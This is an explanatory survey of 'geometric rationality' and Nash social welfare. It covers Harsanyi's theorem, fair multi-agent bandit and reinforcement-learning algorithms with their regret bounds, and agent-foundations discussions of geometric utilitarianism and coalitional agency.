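Harsanyi proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the preferences of the group and all its members satisfy the VNM axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He defended this approach in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The critic who objects to the name "geometric rationality" takes Harsanyi's theorem to show that only utilitarian rules give a group anything we should call preferences.

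No utilitarian with fixed weights would make all of the couple's choices, so the theorem excludes them. Without California, she would choose a lottery between Boston and Atlanta only if she counted one unit of Alice's utility as two of Bob's. Both cities and any lottery between them would then tie, whereas the couple prefer the lottery. With those weights, the cities still tie as fallbacks when there is an 80% chance of California, but the couple then strictly prefer Atlanta. To share that preference, she would have to give Alice more weight.

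But the theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence, which Garrabrant and Diamond deny. Someone who thinks it's better to toss a coin between Robbie and Bobbie can accept Harsanyi's proof as long as they reject this assumption, and the proof doesn't show that they would be wrong to reject it.

Garrabrant asked the critic why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He uses a couple because it makes the desire for fairness easier to see, but he thinks a single person can reasonably treat their own conflicting desires the same way. If Bob does this, his own preferences may violate independence, and Harsanyi's theorem no longer applies to a group that includes him. The critic could reply that Bob lives with the results of all his choices, so he can make up for a loss to one of his desires in a way that he can't for a loss to Alice.

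## What happens when learning algorithms maximize a product of rewards?

A learning algorithm can face the same problem as Alice and Bob when each of its actions gives several people different rewards. Suppose it can pull one of two arms. The first gives Ann a reward of 1 and Ben nothing, and the second gives Ben 1 and Ann nothing. If the algorithm pulls the first arm with probability p, their total expected reward is p + (1 − p) = 1, so every value of p maximizes the total. The product of their expected rewards is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½.

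Computer scientists call this objective Nash social welfare, the product or geometric mean of several people's utilities, and they took it from economics rather than from Garrabrant. In *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020), Hossain, Micha and Shah proposed learning with several people's rewards more than two years before Garrabrant's posts, and they credited the objective to Nash and to research on fair division.

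### Fair bandits

In an ordinary bandit problem, the algorithm tries to find the best arm. Hossain and colleagues consider N people who each get a reward from whichever arm the algorithm pulls, like employees affected by a company's decision. They may disagree about which arm is best, so the algorithm looks for the best probability distribution over arms.

In one example, four people get a reward of 1 from the first arm and nothing from the second, and six people get the reverse. An algorithm that maximizes total reward always pulls the second arm. The product of expected rewards, p⁴(1 − p)⁶, where p is the probability of pulling the first arm, is largest at p = 0.4. This matches the share of people who benefit from the first arm, which is Garrabrant's proportional representation.

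In each round t, the algorithm chooses a distribution pₜ, draws an arm from it, and sees everyone's reward. If NSW(p) is the product of people's true expected rewards under p, the regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σₜ [max_p NSW(p) − NSW(pₜ)]

As in an ordinary bandit problem, the aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T. Hossain and colleagues adapt three standard methods:

- **Explore-first** pulls every arm a fixed number of times, finds the distribution with the highest estimated welfare, and uses it in every remaining round.
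- **Epsilon-greedy** spreads the exploration over all the rounds, so it doesn't need to know T in advance.
- **Upper confidence bound (UCB)** picks the distribution with the highest estimated welfare plus a bonus for arms it has seldom pulled.

The regret of the first two grows like T^(2/3), and the regret of the third like √T, which is the best possible rate. But nobody knew a fast way to find the distribution that the UCB method needs. The logarithm of the product is concave, so it has no separate peaks to get stuck on, but adding the bonus can destroy this property. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2022) fixed this by raising the estimate of each person's reward instead of adding a bonus to the product. Its algorithm's regret grows like √(NKT) for K arms, plus a term NK that depends on T only through logarithms.

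### Product, geometric mean or logarithm?

The same distribution maximizes the product, its Nth root and its logarithm. But a learning algorithm only gets close to that distribution, so how we measure the shortfall also matters. The table shows the example with ten people.

| Chance of pulling the minority's arm | 40% | 1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0012 | 0.00000001 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0 |
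| Logarithm of the product | −6.7 | −18.5 | −∞ |

An algorithm that ignores the minority for 1,000 rounds has a total regret of about 1.2 if we use the product, but 510 if we use the geometric mean. The proof by Jones and colleagues uses the fact that if many people fall well short of the maximum reward even on optimistic estimates, the best achievable product is nearly zero, so the round can't add much regret. Low regret in the product is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm treats a large group fairly.

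We can't avoid the problem by using an existing learning method to maximize the logarithm. The logarithm can be arbitrarily far below zero, and, as Hossain and colleagues point out, a regret bound for the logarithm doesn't give the desired bound for the product.

In *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) use the geometric mean and find that learning becomes much slower. With N people, their algorithm's regret over T rounds grows like T^((N−1)/N), and they prove that no algorithm can have a better exponent. For two people this is still √T, but for ten it is T^0.9. Halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds with two people and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

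Learning is difficult because the geometric mean is very steep near zero. Suppose nine people get 1 and the tenth gets either 0 or 0.001. The algorithm needs roughly a thousand pulls to tell these cases apart, but the geometric mean is 0 in the first and 0.50 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make its average regret shrink to zero if an adversary can choose different rewards in every round and the algorithm observes only the chosen arm's rewards. This holds for both the product and the geometric mean. Suppose each of two arms unpredictably gives a reward of 1 to either Ann or Ben in each round. If the arms always reward different people, choosing each arm with equal probability gives both people an expected reward of ½ per round. If both arms reward the same person in each round, any mixture leaves the other person with nothing in that round. An algorithm that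 observes only one arm's rewards can't distinguish these cases. If it observes every arm's rewards, regret of order √T is possible again, even against an adversary.

### A different patient in every round

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, take the geometric mean over rounds instead. Their example is a clinical trial in which each round brings a new patient, so a good average result could hide careless treatment of the early patients. If μₜ is the mean reward of the arm that the algorithm pulls in round t, and μ* is the best arm's mean reward, the Nash regret is

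NR_T = μ* − (E[μ₁] × E[μ₂] × … × E[μ_T])^(1/T)

For example, suppose a trial has 1,000 patients and two drugs, one that cures 80% and one that cures nobody. The table compares three plans. In each plan, every patient gets the good drug except in the tests the table describes.

| Who tests the useless drug | Expected cures | Geometric mean of patients' chances |
|---|---|---|
| The first patient | 799.2 | 0 |
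| A random one of the first two patients | 799.2 | 0.799 |
| Each of the first 100 patients, with probability ½ | 760 | 0.746 |

The first plan scores zero because one patient had no chance of benefiting. The third plan scores far better, although it gives about 50 patients the useless drug. The standard UCB method tries each arm once at the start, so if the order is fixed, it has the same problem as the first plan. Barman and colleagues show that UCB has no meaningful guarantee for Nash regret.

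Their own algorithm begins by choosing arms uniformly at random, which gives every early patient at least 1/k of the best expected reward when there are k arms. It then picks the arm with the highest value of

m + 4√(m ln T / n)

where m is the arm's average reward so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has pulled it. Unlike the usual bonus, this one is smaller for arms with low average rewards, which helps the algorithm avoid returning to bad arms. A refined version has a Nash regret of order √(k ln T / T), within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

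More recent algorithms weaken the assumptions. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) introduces Welfarist-UCB, which explores uniformly for a short period whose length depends on the data, then runs ordinary UCB. It achieves nearly the same rate without requiring rewards to stay between fixed limits. The paper also covers a family of averages with a parameter p, where p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p = 0 gives the geometric mean, and very negative values give averages that approach the minimum. As p becomes more negative, the objective becomes more egalitarian and the regret bound grows exponentially.

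In linear bandits, each arm has a list of features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, so pulling one arm gives information about others. *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) gave the first results for Nash regret in this setting but left open how the best possible regret depends on the number of features. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) settles that question with an algorithm called FairLinBandit.

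Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects to taking the expectation before the geometric mean. A trial happens only once, and under every plan in the table somebody almost certainly gets the useless drug. Ghosh therefore takes the geometric mean within each possible run of the trial, then averages over runs:

μ* − E[(μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T)^(1/T)]

By this measure, all three plans score essentially zero. Ghosh proves that no algorithm can succeed in general if some arm has a mean reward of exactly zero, because the algorithm has to try that arm to find out. He therefore assumes that every arm's mean is above some positive number, which can be tiny and which the algorithm doesn't need to know. If the bad drug cured one patient in a million instead of nobody, giving it to one of the 1,000 patients would produce a geometric mean of 0.789, almost as high as the best possible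 0.8. It seems odd that a difference too small for any trial to detect matters so much.

With this assumption, Ghosh's algorithm tries the arms in rotation until one has earned enough total reward, then uses a bonus like that of Barman and colleagues. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret shrinks at the same rate as theirs. He also proves that the regret in a single run is low with high probability, which is more useful to the patients in that run.

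| Algorithm | Product over | Average regret, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | N people, without taking the root | √(NK/T) |
| Zhang and colleagues | N people, as a geometric mean | K^(2/N) / T^(1/N) |
| Welfarist-UCB | rounds, after taking expectations | σ√(k/T), where σ measures the noise in rewards |
| Ghosh | rounds, within each run | √(k/T) |

These rates describe very long runs. With two arms and a million rounds, Barman and colleagues' first algorithm explores for about 101,000 rounds. For a trial with 1,000 patients, the same formula gives 2,259 rounds of exploration, more than the whole trial. Ghosh's algorithm would also explore for the whole trial, because it doesn't stop exploring until one drug has cured more than 26,000 patients. Both papers use clinical trials as their motivating example, but as written, neither of these algorithms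 would help in a trial of ordinary size.

### Why a product breaks the Bellman equation

In reinforcement learning, actions also affect which situation, or state, the algorithm faces next. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state s as

V(s) = max over a of (r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)])

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The equation leaves out the rewards earned before reaching s, which is fine when the objective is a sum, because past rewards add the same amount to every option.

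When an algorithm maximizes the product of several people's total rewards, past rewards can change which action is best. Suppose the next action can give either 2 to Ann or 1 to Ben. If Ann already has 4 and Ben has 1, helping Ben is better, because it gives a product of 4 × 2 = 8 rather than 6 × 1 = 6. If Ann has 1 and Ben has 4, helping Ann is better, because it gives 3 × 4 = 12 rather than 1 × 5 = 5. Taking logarithms turns the product over people into a sum, but each person's total over time is still inside a logarithm, so this doesn't restore the Bellman equation.

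An algorithm may therefore need to remember who has received what. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a case with n users. First, a randomly chosen user gets a reward of 1. The algorithm then reaches the same state whoever was chosen, and must pick one user to leave out while each of the others gets 1. If it remembers who got the first reward, it leaves that user out and everyone ends up with 1. If its choice depends only on the current state, it picks the right user with probability 1/n. Otherwise someone ends up with nothing and the geometric mean is 0, so the expected geometric mean is 1/n. We could solve this by including past rewards in the state, but the number of states would then grow very quickly.

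### Fair on average or fair every time?

Suppose an episode consists of a single pull of one of Ann and Ben's two arms, and the algorithm chooses the arm by tossing a fair coin. Ann and Ben each have an expected reward of ½, so the product of expectations is ¼. But one of them always gets nothing, so the expected product is zero. If a third arm gave each of them 0.49, it would score about 0.24 on both measures. The coin toss would score slightly higher than the third arm on the product of expectations, but much lower on the expected product.

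Fan and colleagues maximize the expected geometric mean, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. This never exceeds the geometric mean of the expected rewards. (The same isn't true of the raw product. If Ann and Ben both get 1 or both get nothing, with equal chances, the expected product is ½ and the product of expectations is ¼.)

Garrabrant's rule for couples multiplies expectations, so it can favour a coin toss over either of its outcomes. Fan's objective gives each complete history a single score and averages the scores arithmetically, as any expected utility does, so it can't favour a coin toss in this way.

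Fan's objective also depends on how long an episode lasts. An algorithm that alternates between the two arms for 100 rounds scores zero if each round is an episode. If all 100 rounds are one episode, Ann and Ben get 50 each and the geometric mean is 50. Episode length works like Garrabrant's AM-GM boundary, because it determines which gains can make up for which losses.

The two objectives also differ in how hard they are to maximize. Fan and colleagues note that an existing method can efficiently find the best policy for the geometric mean of expected rewards. For the expected geometric mean, they prove that even getting arbitrarily close to the best policy is intractable, because dividing indivisible goods is a special case of the problem. In that case, items appear one at a time, and each action gives the current item to one user. The best policy produces the division with the highest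 geometric mean, which earlier work had shown to be hard to approximate. If only expected rewards counted, the algorithm could divide an item by giving each user a chance of getting it.

### Welfare Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total future reward. Fan and colleagues store a list of numbers instead, one for each user. For a welfare function W, such as the geometric mean, their algorithm works as follows:

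1. Start the episode with a record of zero reward for each user.
2. In state s, usually take the action with the highest W(past rewards + discounted Q(s, a)). With a small probability ε, take a random action instead.
3. Observe each user's reward r and the next state s′.
4. Find the action a* with the highest W(γQ(s′, a)), ignoring past rewards.
5. Move Q(s, a) a small step towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
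6. Add the discounted reward to the record and repeat from step 2.

Step 2 makes the algorithm favour users who have received little so far. Step 4 doesn't use the record of past rewards, so the table describes a future in which the algorithm no longer takes those rewards into account. Fan and colleagues therefore present the table's entries only as cautious estimates of what the users can get.

The claim that the table always converges rests on a proof with a gap. The proof requires each update to bring any two tables closer together, which doesn't always happen. Suppose one table predicts (4, 1.01) for the first action and (1, 4) for the second, while another predicts (4, 1) and (1, 4.01). No entry differs by more than 0.01, but the first action has the larger product in the first table and the second action has the larger product in the second. The updates therefore move toward (4, 1.01)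 and (1, 4.01), which differ by 3 in each entry. The algorithm may still converge in many problems, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated grid worlds, using episodes of 10,000 steps and averaging results over 50 runs. In the first, a taxi carries one passenger at a time between several pairs of locations. Each delivery earns a reward of 30 for the user representing that pair, and some pairs are much harder to serve than others. In the second, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid collects gold, gems and swords, which appear and disappear at random, and each type of resource counts as a user.

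In both worlds, Welfare Q-learning had a higher average geometric mean than three alternatives: maximizing a weighted sum with the best weights found, switching at regular intervals between policies that each serve one user, and using the Welfare Q-learning table without the record of past rewards. In the taxi world, the weighted sum earned the most total reward but had the lowest geometric mean, because it concentrated on the easiest deliveries. Welfare Q-learning earned the second-highest total. It beat the version without the record on both measures, so remembering past rewards helped.

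Switching between users worked nearly as well for the taxi, but only after a search found the best interval between switches, 227 steps. Switching did worse at collecting resources, where an agent that concentrates on one type passes up others nearby.

The geometric mean also had an advantage over a weighted sum in the second world. When all the resources were worth the same, the agent maximizing the weighted sum largely neglected swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the value of a sword to 50, that agent collected swords and ignored gems. The agent maximizing the geometric mean collected a similar balance both times, because rescaling a resource's value doesn't change its best policy.

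Learning became slower as the number of users grew. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves regret bounds for Nash social welfare that also grow exponentially with the number of users. For n users and episodes of H steps, the upper bound contains H^(n+1) and the lower bound contains (H/2)^n. Part of this growth may just be a matter of scale, because the raw product of their rewards can reach H^n if each user can earn up to H.

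Recent work mostly extends the bandit version. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives each arm several kinds of reward that people weigh differently, then multiplies together each person's weighted total. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) lets the algorithm test some arms before deciding who gets which. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies Nash social welfare to learning from comparisons between arms.

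### What fairness costs, and who sets the zero

Proportional shares can reduce total reward. In the example with ten people, always pulling the majority's arm gives a total of 6 per round, while the 40–60 mixture gives 5.2. The loss can be much larger when the stakes are unequal. If one arm gives Ann 100 and the other gives Ben 1, maximizing the product still divides the pulls equally, so the total falls from 100 to 50.5. If the rewards are lives saved, the equal split is hard to defend. If they are ratings on two people's private scales, neither the total nor the loss has a clear meaning.

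Zeros also cause practical problems. Early in an episode, some users have usually received nothing, so every action that leaves one of them at zero gets the same score. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues therefore maximize the sum of ln(R + λ), where R is a user's total reward and λ is a small positive number. They want an algorithm to prefer giving two users 4 each over giving one user 10 and the other nothing, and whether it does depends on λ. With λ = 1 it does, since 5 × 5 is more than 11 × 1, but with any λ above 8 it prefers the unequal split.

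Adding a constant to everyone's rewards can even remove a minority's share. Suppose each of the ten people also gets a reward of c in every round, whichever arm the algorithm pulls. The best probability of pulling the minority's arm is then (4 − 2c)/10, or zero if that is negative. It falls from 40% when c is 0 to 20% when c is 1 and zero when c is 2, although nobody's preferences between the arms have changed. Fan and colleagues begin their paper with a delivery company whose algorithm neglects some locations. If the company maximizes a product, its engineers still have to decide whether zero means no deliveries or the service each location had before, and their choice may greatly affect the service each location gets.

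## What have researchers in agent foundations made of the proposal?

Readers have praised Garrabrant's series highly but built little on it. Most responses come from people interested in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to have goals and act on them. The follow-ups are forum posts and comments, apart from one unfinished paper that doesn't cite Garrabrant.

Garrabrant had planned to make the series his main project for December 2022, but finished it in a one-week sprint after FTX collapsed. He was writing for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. He hoped they would stop feeling guilty about taking time off to have fun, and stop giving in to Pascal's muggings based on how much matter the universe contains. He also wanted to prevent the movement from being taken over by longtermism, which gives priority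 to improving the distant future.

In LessWrong's review of the posts of 2022, one reviewer put "decent probability" on the series being the year's most important contribution. The reviewer thought that if there are good reasons to bet like Kelly even without diminishing returns, they should change people's life plans and how humanity uses its resources. But the reviewer didn't know how to apply or confirm the ideas, and was sad to have seen so little built on them. Another reader suggested that the series got few responses because the formal change from adding to multiplying looks trivial and it is hard to understand why it matters. Both readers were judging how important the ideas would be if they were right, and neither claimed to have checked whether they are.

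### Looking for a foundation

One commenter proposed a simple case in which multiplying subagents' scores is correct. An agent needs two puzzle pieces, and finding only one is worth nothing. It has a subagent for each piece, and each subagent scores a plan by the chance of finding its piece. If the two searches are independent, the chance of finding both pieces is the product of the scores.

This explains the multiplication, but not the preference for tossing a coin. Suppose one plan gives a 90% chance of finding the first piece and a 10% chance of finding the second, and another plan gives the reverse. Each plan has a 9% chance of success, and so does a coin toss between them, so the agent in the puzzle, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, has no reason to prefer the toss. Garrabrant's rule would favor the toss because it averages each subagent's chances first, giving 50% for each piece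 and a product of 25%.

The series of posts that includes *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* is a more ambitious attempt. Its author, who credits Garrabrant with changing their mind, calls the view geometric utilitarianism. The main theorem is that every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, maximizes some weighted product of utilities. It assumes a finite number of people, each with something at stake. The possible outcomes must include lotteries and form a closed, bounded set, and each person's utility must be zero at either their least favourite option or the disagreement point.

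For an outcome p that gives everyone something, we can prove the theorem in three steps:

1. Because lotteries are available and p is efficient, there are utilitarian weights φ for which no outcome has a higher weighted sum of utilities than p.
2. Give each person the geometric weight ψᵢ = φᵢpᵢ / (φ₁p₁ + … + φₙpₙ). These weights add up to 1.
3. For any other outcome u, take the ratio uᵢ/pᵢ for each person. With the weights ψ, the arithmetic average of these ratios is the weighted sum for u divided by the weighted sum for p, which is at most 1. Their geometric average can't be higher, so u can't have a larger product than p.

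If everyone's weight is positive, p is the only outcome with the largest product. In Ann and Ben's original bargaining problem, an even lottery between X and Z gave her 3.5 and him 0.3. This lottery has the largest product if Ann's weight is 7/8 and Ben's is 1/8. No utilitarian weights make it the only best outcome, because any weights that make it best make X and Z just as good.

The formula gives a weight of zero to anyone left with nothing by an outcome, which can create ties. Suppose Alice decides how much money she and Bob receive, up to $100 each, and his share doesn't reduce hers. If his weight is zero, giving him nothing ties with giving him $100. The series breaks such ties by giving everyone a tiny positive weight and letting it shrink.

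The author compares this theorem with the VNM theorem, which is much stronger. A VNM agent has a single utility function that covers all her choices, while these weights only have to fit one outcome from one set of options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for Ann and Ben maximizes a weighted product if Ann's weight is about 0.35, but if we remove X, her weight has to fall to about 0.29. If we choose the weights afterwards, we can describe any efficient procedure as geometric maximization. The author recognizes that the weights are most useful when we know them before we know the answer, as in Nash bargaining, where they are equal.

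A second result is that maximizing the weighted product usually makes people's utilities change smoothly with the weights. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, and Alice's weight rises from 49% to 51%. Maximizing the weighted sum moves all the money from Bob to Alice, while maximizing the weighted product moves $2. The author first claimed that the change is always smooth, then corrected this because it can fail when someone's weight reaches zero.

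### Whose claims count, and for how much?

Geometric utilitarianism doesn't specify which options are permissible or how much weight each person has. The author wants to use these choices to account for consent and fairness. If Alice may pollute by default, Bob has to pay her to stop; otherwise, she has to pay him for permission. But she shouldn't have to compensate people who dislike her haircut. The author divides morality into choosing the options, choosing the weights and combining them into a decision, and claims to solve only the last, although most moral disagreements are about the first two.

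The weights also affect how much to give to charity. Suppose a woman has a part with a weight of 2% that cares about birds, and that its utility is proportional to the number of birds she saves. She will spend 2% of her budget on birds whether a dollar saves one bird or a hundred. The author suggests that this kind of bargaining could explain why people's willingness to pay rises much less than the number of birds they could help. It also supports Garrabrant's aim of letting altruists enjoy themselves without guilt, because the part that wants to help others doesn't get the whole budget, however much good it could do. The theorem can't settle the dispute with ordinary utilitarians, who would reply that a hundred birds matter more than one and that a rule that ignores the difference is mistaken.

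Readers also disagreed about what a fair deal is. In the example of 100 tokens, each worth a penny to Alice and $10 million to Bob, the author recommends splitting the money equally. One reader objected that this gives no credit for having a good exchange rate, since the split would be the same if Alice's rate were as good as Bob's. The author answered that Alice and Bob need each other's agreement, and that Bob got his better rate by luck. The author added that if Bob had paid to get that rate, he should recover those costs before they divide the rest. Another reader thought a purely rational Alice shouldn't expect more than $1, the most she could get by exchanging all the tokens herself. Nobody disputed that Bob should be the one to exchange the tokens.

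The same post also discusses people trading their weights in a shared decision instead of money. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had studied a learning system that serves several people with different beliefs by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. Bayes' rule moves weight towards whoever predicts events better, much as money moved between the two friends betting on a coin. The post suggests replacing the sum with a product, but doesn't work out how such a system would behave.

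### Agents made of agents

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, is interested in how an agent's goals change as it becomes more intelligent. In *Coalitional agency*, he imagines an AI whose goals are subagents, each pursuing its own interests and bargaining with the others over how the AI develops. This might stop the AI from simplifying its goals down to a single one. He names Garrabrant's series as a significant influence because it persuaded him that the result of bargaining needn't satisfy the VNM axioms.

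Ngo calls the idea "speculative and vague" and asks what axiom could replace independence. He also notes that subagents have nobody to enforce their agreements. A later version of an agent may be tempted to break a promise that an earlier, less intelligent version made. Ngo suggests that it might keep the promise because it wants its own successors to do the same. Garrabrant convinced him that he had been combining two separate ideas: that a large agent has obligations to existing agents, and that large agents form when smaller ones merge. A group could have such obligations however it formed.

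In July 2026, a commenter linked to *Coalitional agency* under a post arguing that agency isn't a natural kind. Ngo's page for the MATS mentoring programme, *Richard Ngo*, lists a project that treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests.

In 2025, Ngo looked for a "scale-free" theory of agency, which would describe people, companies and countries in the same terms as the parts of a mind. He borrows from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts what it wants and acts to make the prediction true. The agent's goals are probability distributions over outcomes, and the logarithm of an outcome's probability can serve as that outcome's utility. Ngo says geometric rationality provides one intuition for this use of the logarithm.

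He also argues, as the geometric utilitarianism posts do, that adding up utilities is a poor way to merge two agents. If Alice and Bob both value cake linearly, their successor will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or not care who gets it. One reader replied that an Alice with truly linear utility doesn't need a guaranteed share. Suppose their ingredients can make ten cakes for one of them or nine for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who can have ten. Dividing the ingredients equally gives each of them 5 or 4.5 cakes, an average of 4.75. Giving everything to whoever can have ten gives each an average of 5, so a successor that maximizes the total is better for both.

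Ngo agreed, but said this solution breaks down easily in practice. He rewrote the passage to emphasize that the loser has a reason to back out. Another reader pointed out that two agents can reach any efficient compromise by building an expected-utility maximizer, tossing a coin first if necessary, as suggested for the paperclip and staple makers. Ngo replied that they often can't build it without giving one of them control over the other. A marriage might be most efficient if one spouse made every decision and took full account of the other's interests, but few people would trust a spouse that much. The disagreement is more about what real agents can build and enforce than about mathematics.

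Ngo responds by looking for procedures that reward honesty, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose. He suggests prediction markets for an agent's beliefs and auctions for its plans. His approach differs somewhat from Garrabrant's, because Nash bargaining doesn't reward honesty. When Ann and Ben both get zero without a deal, the Nash solution gives Ben 0.6. If he falsely claims he could get 0.4 without her, it gives him 0.7. Ngo still thinks agents could use a bargaining solution to choose the procedure, though he knows of little work on this.

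Some of his readers doubt that agency is scale-free. One argued that individuals are special in evolution, since the parts of an animal survive or die together while separate animals can compete. Groups small enough for everyone to know each other also work differently from large bureaucracies. This objection applies to Garrabrant too, because he uses the same formula for couples, possible selves and hypotheses.

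### When the parts disagree

Sandy Tanwisuth develops Ngo's approach in another direction. The draft paper by Tanwisuth (2025), *Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities*, describes an agent with several internal experts, each of which gives every action a score from 0 to 1. The agent acts only if it passes two tests, and otherwise abstains:

- **Sufficiency.** If the agent summarizes two sets of scores in the same way, they must lead to nearly the same probabilities of action.
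- **Stability.** Any two acceptable ways of weighting the experts must also lead to nearly the same probabilities.

For given weights W, the probability of action a is proportional to exp((W₁Q₁(a) + … + WₙQₙ(a))/τ), where Qᵢ(a) is expert i's score for a. A smaller τ makes the agent favour the highest-scoring action more strongly. Because an exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, this is a weighted geometric average of the probabilities each expert would assign alone, rescaled to sum to 1. Garrabrant's method requires weights for the subagents, while Tanwisuth's agent acts only when the choice of weights makes little difference.

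The draft's worked example contains an error. One expert scores three actions 1, 0 and 0, and another scores them 1, 0.1 and 0. With τ = 0.2, Tanwisuth reports a relative entropy of 0.041 between the experts' probabilities, which is above the threshold of 0.01, so the agent abstains. But the formula gives the first action a probability of 98.7% under one expert and 98.2% under the other, and the relative entropy is only about 0.001, so the agent passes the stability test. More fundamentally, abstaining also has consequences, which may be worse than those of any action the experts are considering.

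### Can the parts do without expected utility?

In the December 2025 explainer, the author tries to replace the expected-utility maximizers inside a geometrically rational agent with the explainer's simple counters of dollars or bananas. The author doubts that exploitation within a mind is harmless just because all the parts survive together, and finds by introspection that some parts value other things more than survival.

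But a part that counts dollars still has to choose between a sure $50 and a gamble on $100. Whether it averages its count arithmetically or geometrically, it still maximizes expected utility (as long as the count can't be zero).

The explainer also shows how Kelly betting relates to Thompson sampling. If we treat heads and tails as two hypotheses with weights of 60% and 40%, a Thompson sampler stakes all her money on heads with probability 60% and on tails with probability 40%. If she can divide her money, she can make both bets in those proportions. At even odds this amounts to the Kelly bet, as it did for heads-self and tails-self. This connects two of Garrabrant's examples, but it treats each result of a single toss as a separate hypothesis, as the agent in the suitcase problem does with each combination.

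Many of the explainer's open questions are about how the parts interact. Its author asks what happens if they sign contracts, make threats or fight over a long series of decisions. With three or more parts, two might want to cooperate without the third, so it isn't clear what each would get without an agreement. The author assumes for simplicity that each would act alone. It's also unclear what each part knows and which actions it controls. For example, if two parts regulate a person's temperature, one might control shivering and the other sweating.
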